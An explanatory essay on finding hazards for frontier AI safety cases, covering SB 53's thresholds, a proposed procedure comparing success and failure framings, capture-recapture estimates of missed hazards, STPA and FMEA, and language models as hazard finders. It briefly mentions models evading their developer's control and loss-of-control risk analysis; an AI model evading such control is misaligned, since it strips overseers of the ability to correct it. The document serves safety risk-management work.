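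California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each of these companies must publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, and uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risk from using its models internally.

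The law defines a catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of several listed kinds of event, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. If a novice injured ten people with serious help from the chatbot, the incident would fall below the threshold, even though the claim that the chatbot was safe had failed.

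SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires them to report critical safety incidents. These duties may reveal hazards after release. The law does not require a developer to argue that its model is safe enough to release. A company can comply with a description of its risk assessment process and a short summary of the results. The summary could show outsiders which harms the company considered, but neither the description nor the summary has to include the routes to harm that its staff thought of.

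The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and publishes research on what a good safety case would look like, but it has no power to demand one. In 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, some of them from the institute, drafted a template for arguing that a model can't give dangerous help with cyberattacks. The template follows the pattern of Clymer and colleagues' inability argument. Directly beneath the top claim, it lists the ways an attacker could cause harm, and the proxy tasks are based on that list.

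In this template, the safety argument requires a list of harms, so a reviewer sees the two together. But like the EU's scenarios and Anthropic's Claim 7, the template leaves open how a developer can tell that its list is long enough.

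## Using both framings and estimating what was missed

To judge roughly whether a list of hazards is long enough, a developer can have two groups search separately. If the groups produce nearly the same list, there may be little left to find, but if their lists barely overlap, both have probably missed a lot. Assigning half the people to success framing and half to failure framing produces two lists to compare, and the developer doesn't have to guess which framing finds more.

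### A combined procedure

The procedure below is a proposal. Nobody seems to have tested it as a whole, though evidence supports some of its steps. A developer could run it before release, or a regulator could run it with its own staff.

1. The organiser writes a page about the system and its top claim, then two announcements with the same date and the same harm. In one, a novice has made a weapon with the chatbot's help. In the other, no novice has got serious help.
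2. The organiser pairs people who do similar jobs and tosses a coin to decide who in each pair gets which announcement.
3. Everyone writes alone for 20 minutes. The failure group lists causes of the disaster. The success group lists what kept the chatbot safe, then asks how each condition could stop holding. Both groups hand in hazards worded in the same way.
4. Two people who took no part merge the duplicates, first separately and then together. They keep a private record of who wrote what.
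5. At least three outsiders rate each hazard for plausibility, severity and novelty, without knowing which group it came from.
6. The team attaches each hazard to the claim it would undermine. A hazard that fits no claim may point to a gap in the safety case.
7. The organiser names one person to answer each hazard by a set date, with evidence, a change to the system or a written acceptance of the risk.
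8. The organiser works out how far the two lists overlap and decides whether to search again.

There is good evidence for having people write alone. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) consider finding defects a task for individuals, and cite experiments in which meetings uncovered few additional defects. A short meeting afterwards may still help. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that a hospital team met to discuss a facilitator's list of 34 possible failures in lung radiotherapy, and removed two and added four.

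Merging duplicates is difficult because people can disagree about which entries match. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared lists from two workshops about the same clinic. Two researchers independently judged which entries matched, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They had to add a category for partial matches and talk through their disagreements.

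Gallop's panel also rated risks without knowing their source, but raters may disagree widely. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed two safety experts' scores for 171 defeaters, which a language model had written for the safety arguments of a car's cruise control and CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, depending on the system and what the experts were scoring. In the worst case, they gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters, but both gave mostly high marks, so chance alone would have produced about as many matches. A developer should therefore give its raters written definitions and worked examples, and keep any hazard that even one rater considers severe.

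The case for assigning someone to respond to each hazard comes mostly from teams that listed problems and then did nothing about them, as most of Roose's game developers did. Having some people imagine success and others imagine failure has the weakest support of any step, because experiments have shown only that the imagined outcome affects people's confidence and the kinds of causes they name.

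### Order, people and wording

Each person starts with one framing, so neither comes first for the group as a whole. Afterwards the groups can swap announcements and add to their lists. The organiser should leave these additions out of the overlap calculation, because by then everyone has worked with both framings. No experiment seems to have tested which framing a small team should use if it has time for only one, but failure is probably the better choice, because a safety case built downward from its top claim already lists conditions for success.

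Both groups need insiders and outsiders, because each tends to notice causes that the other misses. Random assignment within pairs stops one group from getting all the people who know the system best. Potts and colleagues matched their workshops similarly, with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer in each. Outsiders are often missing from this kind of work. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) found external experts in only 38% of 62 studies.

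The two announcements should be equally specific, or the organiser will be comparing levels of detail as well as outcomes. The good outcome also has to be about safety, because if the announcement is that the chatbot was a triumph, people will explain its sales. A second session about a different harm guards against defining the disaster too narrowly.

### Estimating how many hazards both groups missed

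Biologists face a similar problem when they count animals they can't all see. In a method called capture-recapture, they catch some, mark them and let them go, then catch a second batch. The share of the second batch that already has marks indicates what share of the whole population they caught the first time. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates the method's introduction to software inspections to 1992. In that setting, inspectors replace trapping days and faults replace animals.

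Suppose the success group lists 24 hazards and the failure group lists 30, and 12 are on both lists. Together they have found 24 + 30 − 12 = 42 different hazards. The failure group found 12 of the success group's 24, or half. If it was just as good at finding all the others, its 30 hazards are half of the total:

estimated total = 24 × 30 / 12 = 60

That leaves 60 − 42 = 18 hazards that neither group found.

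The figure of 18 is very uncertain. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which estimates how many patients two medical databases missed, uses a slightly adjusted formula that works better for small numbers. For the chatbot it gives (25 × 31 / 13) − 1, or about 59, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 42 to 75. The groups have already found 42, so they could have missed anywhere from 0 to 33.

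The estimate also depends on how strictly the people merging the lists match items. If they accept only 9 matches, the estimated total rises to 80, with 35 still missing. If they accept 15, it falls to 48, with 9 missing. The organiser should report the estimates for both strict and lenient matching.

### Why the estimate can be too low or too high

The formula works only if the second group is equally likely to find a hazard whether or not the first group found it. But some hazards are easier to think of than others. Suppose there are 20 obvious hazards and 80 obscure ones, and each group has a 90% chance of finding any obvious hazard and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each group lists 18 obvious hazards and 8 obscure ones, 26 in all. About 17 are on both lists, nearly all of them obvious. The estimated total is 26 × 26 / 17, or about 40. The groups have found 35 different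 hazards, so the developer believes that about 5 are missing when 65 are.

The estimate will instead be too high if each framing mostly finds a different kind of hazard. Suppose there are 60 hazards, 30 in which a safeguard quietly lapses and 30 in which someone attacks. The success group finds 20 lapses and 5 attacks. The failure group finds 6 lapses and 24 attacks. If chance decides which hazards of each kind they find, they will share about 4 lapses and 4 attacks. The estimated total is 25 × 30 / 8, or about 94. The groups have found 47 different hazards between them, so the developer thinks they missed another 47, when they missed only 13.

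Both errors can occur at once, and you can't tell from the two lists alone which is larger. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty. In French hospital data, the doctors who code a diagnosis are often the ones who report the case to other registers, so patients on one list tend to be on the others. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources, because nobody can test whether two are independent without a third.

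A developer can get more sources from the same session by treating each writer as a separate inspector. Briand and colleagues tested this on requirements documents whose defects they already knew, including 29 in a 17-page description of a cash machine. The inspectors were software professionals at NASA. With fewer than four inspectors, no formula was accurate enough, and estimates could be far too low. With four or five, the best formulas were typically off by 5% to 16%, usually on the low side.

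Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife formula for four inspectors, because it allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Its simplest version uses the number of hazards that only one person named. If eight writers name 42 different hazards, and 20 of those are named by only one writer, the estimated total is 42 + (7/8) × 20 = 59.5. When many hazards are named by only one writer, a ninth writer would probably add more.

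*A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content*, the fuller journal version of the research, found theoretical problems with adding a fixed percentage to correct a formula that usually underestimates, and the data confirmed these problems. The direction of the error can also change. In *Evaluation of capture recapture models* (2008), estimates for requirements documents from a student course were too low after one inspection and too high after two.

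Hazards of frontier systems are much harder to count than mistakes in 17 pages of text. No formula can account for a hazard that nobody in the room could have imagined. None accounts for severity either, even though one missing hazard could matter more than the other 17.

### When to stop searching

The overlap is better evidence that hazards were missed than that the search was complete. If two lists of 25 share only three hazards, the developer needs to keep looking. If they share 23, the groups may have searched well, or they may have overlooked the same hazards.

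The developer could set a stopping rule before the first session. For example, the developer might keep adding pairs of people, one person for each framing, until two pairs in a row contribute nothing the raters consider severe. The rule could also require at least one search by a more structured method. Following it can't take too much time, because busy people abandon this kind of work. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a hospital trial in which staff proposed 19 risk assessments and completed eight. They dropped seven of the others because participants had no time. The organiser should book the raters before anyone starts writing.

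### Methods that rely less on imagination

Safety engineers have several methods for making people consider parts of a system they might otherwise skip. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the first three in the table. The fourth, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), grew out of Leveson's work on accidents.

| Method | What people do | A question about the chatbot |
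|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification workshop (HAZID) | Experts brainstorm early in a project about hazards, what could trigger them and which safeguards exist | What could go wrong when business customers connect their own tools? |
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | They apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each thing the system is meant to do | What if the filter sends more alerts than staff can read? |
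| Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) | They divide the system into parts and ask how each could fail, why, and with what effect | What if the account database goes down? |
| STPA | They map who or what controls each process and ask how each control action could be unsafe | What if staff suspend an account too late? |

HAZID still depends heavily on what people happen to think of, while the other methods give them a grid to fill in. With HAZOP, for example, someone has to consider "less" screening even if everyone came to the meeting worried about jailbreaks.

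Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out the method in four stages. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which can include people, teams and software. Next they examine each control action in four ways, and finally they work out what could cause each unsafe action. For "staff suspend a suspicious account", the third stage might produce these entries:

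- Staff don't suspend the account.
- Staff suspend it, but this deletes the chat logs that investigators need.
- Staff suspend it a day after the user has got the help.
- Staff lift the suspension before anyone has finished investigating.

STPA can reveal a hazard even when nothing breaks. The filter may flag the right chats and the staff may read at a normal pace, but an alert can still wait a week because there are too many. Analysts also turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "staff must read every serious alert within an hour". They therefore start from failure and end with conditions for success, which they can put directly in a safety case.

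Mylius suggests using STPA to check whether other methods have covered everything. He also cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and by Google's own assessment, looking for them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Google did not compare the results with those of another method.

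Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary frontier developer reconstructed from public documents. They rejected HAZOP because it works best when every part has a clear purpose and nobody is trying to defeat the system, and FMEA because it concentrates on parts failing one at a time. The three chosen methods gave different but complementary results. One result was that the published rules name someone who can widen a model's deployment but nobody who can narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues warn that other analysts would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards, so even a filled-in grid depends on who drew it.

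### Two methods applied to one clinic

Potts and colleagues studied a British service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One group of five used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator asks what would happen if each step of the work went wrong. Another group of five used a health-care version of FMEA. The SWIFT group listed 61 risks and the FMEA group 72. More than half of the risks on each list had no match, even a partial one, on the other. The FMEA group gave 12 risks its highest rating and decided to investigate them further, and none of these had a full match on the SWIFT list.

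Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match and estimated that there were about 190 risks in total. The two groups had found around 110 between them, so about 80 were still missing.

Earlier investigations at the service had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a major source of danger, but it was largely absent from both lists. Neither group mentioned needle safety. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but "parked" the subject because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise. Both groups had worked from the same diagram of tasks, which covered only what the service directly controlled. Sharing a diagram makes people overlook the same things, which on its own would make the estimate of 190 too low. A chatbot team whose diagram covers only the company's own servers could miss the stolen copy of the model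 in the same way.

It is hard to tell how much of the difference between the lists came from the methods, because the FMEA workshop took six hours and the SWIFT workshop two, and the participants were different people. Different people using the same method can disagree just as much. When two hospital teams each ran an FMEA on the same two antibiotics, each listed 50 possible failures, and only 17 were on both lists. So a small overlap between a success group's list and a failure group's list wouldn't prove that the framings find different hazards. The developer would also need to know how much the lists from two failure groups overlap.

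*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) checked those teams' work against three years of incident reports. The teams had foreseen the kind of failure involved in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents (59%). Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most common kind of incident in the database. A senior doctor who had not taken part noticed further omissions, such as checking for allergies. But only three of the 56 outsiders the researchers approached sent comments, which is another reason to book reviewers in advance.

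Shebl and colleagues also criticise FMEA teams' practice of ranking failures by multiplying scores for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do 8, 3 and 8, but raising severity by one point takes the first product to 256 and the second only to 216. In the combined procedure, raters should keep severity and plausibility as separate scores, so that low plausibility can't obscure catastrophic severity.

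Lists from different methods may count different things. Hindmarsh and colleagues' review includes a study of a radiosurgery system in which FMEA produced 132 failure modes, while STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 causal scenarios. These totals don't show which method found more. Across the review, one team listed 7 hazards and another 594, partly because they analysed different systems and partly because some teams divide their work more finely.

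### Language models as hazard finders

Language models can fill in a grid quickly. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses a model to carry out STPA. The software creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip a combination. But the model also writes the list of controllers, so if it leaves out the customer who can switch off the filter, there will be no slots for that customer.

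Models from five vendors produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. In another test, Tetteh and colleagues checked which of the tool's 29 safety principles models arrived at when analysing the tool itself. A strong pair of models recovered 26, and a weaker pair recovered 15. Results depend heavily on the model, and tests of older models may understate what newer ones can do. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) called model-based searches for defeaters promising but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgment.

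Software also has trouble merging entries. An early version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool reported total disagreement between two models because they used different names for the same controllers. The researchers then matched entries by shared words, but for most kinds of entry this gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than comparing meanings. If software recognised only 4 of the chatbot team's 12 shared hazards, the estimated total would rise from 60 to 180. A model can suggest matches, but people should check them.

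Several models also don't count as several independent searchers. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models and experts listed the limitations of research papers about microbes and cancer. The models tended to emphasise the same limitations, while the experts generally gave different ones. If models also list overlapping hazards, a developer that treats five models as five independent inspectors will see a large overlap and conclude that little is missing. It would be safer to run the models under both framings and count everything they produce as one list.

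Language models should add hazards to the list but not remove any. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that all five models it tested gave cybersecurity risks lower average ratings than senior and specialist experts did. The experts may have been too worried, but wrongly keeping a hazard usually wastes a few hours' work, whereas wrongly removing one could leave a possible cause of disaster unaddressed.

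### The missing experiment

Researchers could test the two framings on past systems whose later problems are now known. Participants would read only what was available before release and list hazards, and the researchers would count how many of the real problems each person named. Gallop used one historical project this way. Using four would be better because the result wouldn't depend on the oddities of a single case.

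Famous accidents are unsuitable because participants may remember what happened. Public databases of AI incidents are also a poor source. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many rely on voluntary reports and may contain the events that got the most attention instead of the most likely or severe ones. Internal incident logs for retired models would be better, if developers agreed to share them. Near misses and audit findings should also count. If each person is likely to name about ten known hazards, every answer key needs perhaps 30.

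Participants would work alone, with the same documents and the same amount of time. Half would imagine success and half failure, and both groups would then write hazards in the same form, as in the combined procedure. Judges who don't know the framing would compare each list with the answer key. They would also rate the plausibility of hazards that aren't in the key, since a real hazard may not have caused an incident yet.

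Suppose one framing leads people to find an average of 10 known hazards and the other 8, with a standard deviation of 4. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4² / (10 − 8)² ≈ 63 people per group,

or 64 after a small correction. That makes 128 people, with 16 per framing for each of the four systems. If the true difference is only one hazard, they need about 250 per group. A third group that simply lists hazards, without imagining any outcome, would show whether either framing is worth using at all. It would add at least another 64 people.

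Researchers could use the same data to test the combined procedure with little extra work. Briand and colleagues simulated inspection teams by taking every possible combination of their inspectors. Researchers could similarly draw thousands of simulated teams of eight from the individual lists, some using only the success framing, some only the failure framing and some split evenly, and calculate what share of the answer key each team covers. They could also apply the overlap formula to the known hazards and compare its estimate with the true total.

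Language models could also take the test, as long as their training ended before anyone published the incidents. Otherwise a model might recall a problem instead of foreseeing it.

The framing that helps individuals find the most hazards might not be the best one for a whole team. Suppose people who imagine failure find 10 known hazards on average and people who imagine success find 8. Suppose also that a team of eight who all imagine failure covers 60% of the answer key, while a mixed team of the same size covers 70%. A developer should then keep both groups, because the people who imagined success found some hazards that the others missed.
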